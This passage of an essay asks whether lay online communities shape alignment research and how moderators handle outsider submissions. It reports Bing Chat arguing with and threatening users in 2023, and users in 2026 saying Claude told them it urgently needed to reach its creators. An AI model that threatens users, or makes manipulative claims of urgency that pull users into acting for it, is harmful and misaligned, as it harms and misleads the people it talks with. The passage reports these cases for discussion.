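LessWrong already accepts some weaker work from students because they benefit from criticism, but AI-written posts may soon reach the same standard. One commenter there proposed raising the bar for the main site and letting students submit elsewhere. A similar channel might work for outsiders, particularly if it required a result that others could check quickly. It wouldn't much help people with conceptual ideas, which are already the hardest to check. Asking for experiments also has limits, since some of Raemon's newer cases looked plausible enough that the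 moderators disagreed about whether they were legitimate.

### Looking for a changed conclusion

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an argument from a lay community overturning an established conclusion in alignment research. This is weaker evidence against lay influence than it sounds, because researchers may read Reddit without citing it, and the same person can post anonymously on r/singularity and under their own name on the Alignment Forum. But an important reversal would probably have left some trace.

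Bing's chatbot is one of the closer examples of lay users shaping research discussion. In February 2023, people shared conversations on Reddit and Twitter in which it argued with users and sometimes threatened them. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, collected examples in a widely read LessWrong post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, and wrote that he was surprised by how bad the model's fine-tuning appeared to be. Public users therefore changed at least one researcher's estimate of how well companies were training their products, though not his view of what alignment is or why it might fail. He would also soon have seen the same behavior by using Bing himself.

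LessWrong moved toward tangible risks after ChatGPT's release, and the clustering of Reddit posts from early 2026 also pointed to worries about present disruption. Public discussion could have influenced LessWrong, or LessWrong's users, who also had access to ChatGPT, could have become more interested in present systems without paying attention to Reddit. Separating the two explanations would require finding subjects that became popular on Reddit first and checking whether LessWrong's posts about them cited public discussions.

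Lay submissions have at least made one moderator think about a question that could become important. In 2026 the moderator, Raemon, reported that twice in one week, new users had asked for help because Claude had told them it urgently needed to speak to its creators. Raemon was still fairly confident that this was role-play, but felt worse about dismissing these users than about dismissing earlier ones. These users seemed to believe they were in a science fiction story and were trying to do the right thing.

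Someone suggested a separate website for such messages, where researchers could also study them. Raemon worried that the users would reinforce one another's misunderstandings, but also thought that an AI might one day really try to reach its makers, and wanted a way to recognize a real attempt. A message about existence is not very informative if the user has been discussing existence with Claude. But if the user has asked for help with a web app and Claude unexpectedly says it has something to tell its creator, Raemon thinks people should take the message seriously, though not necessarily literally.
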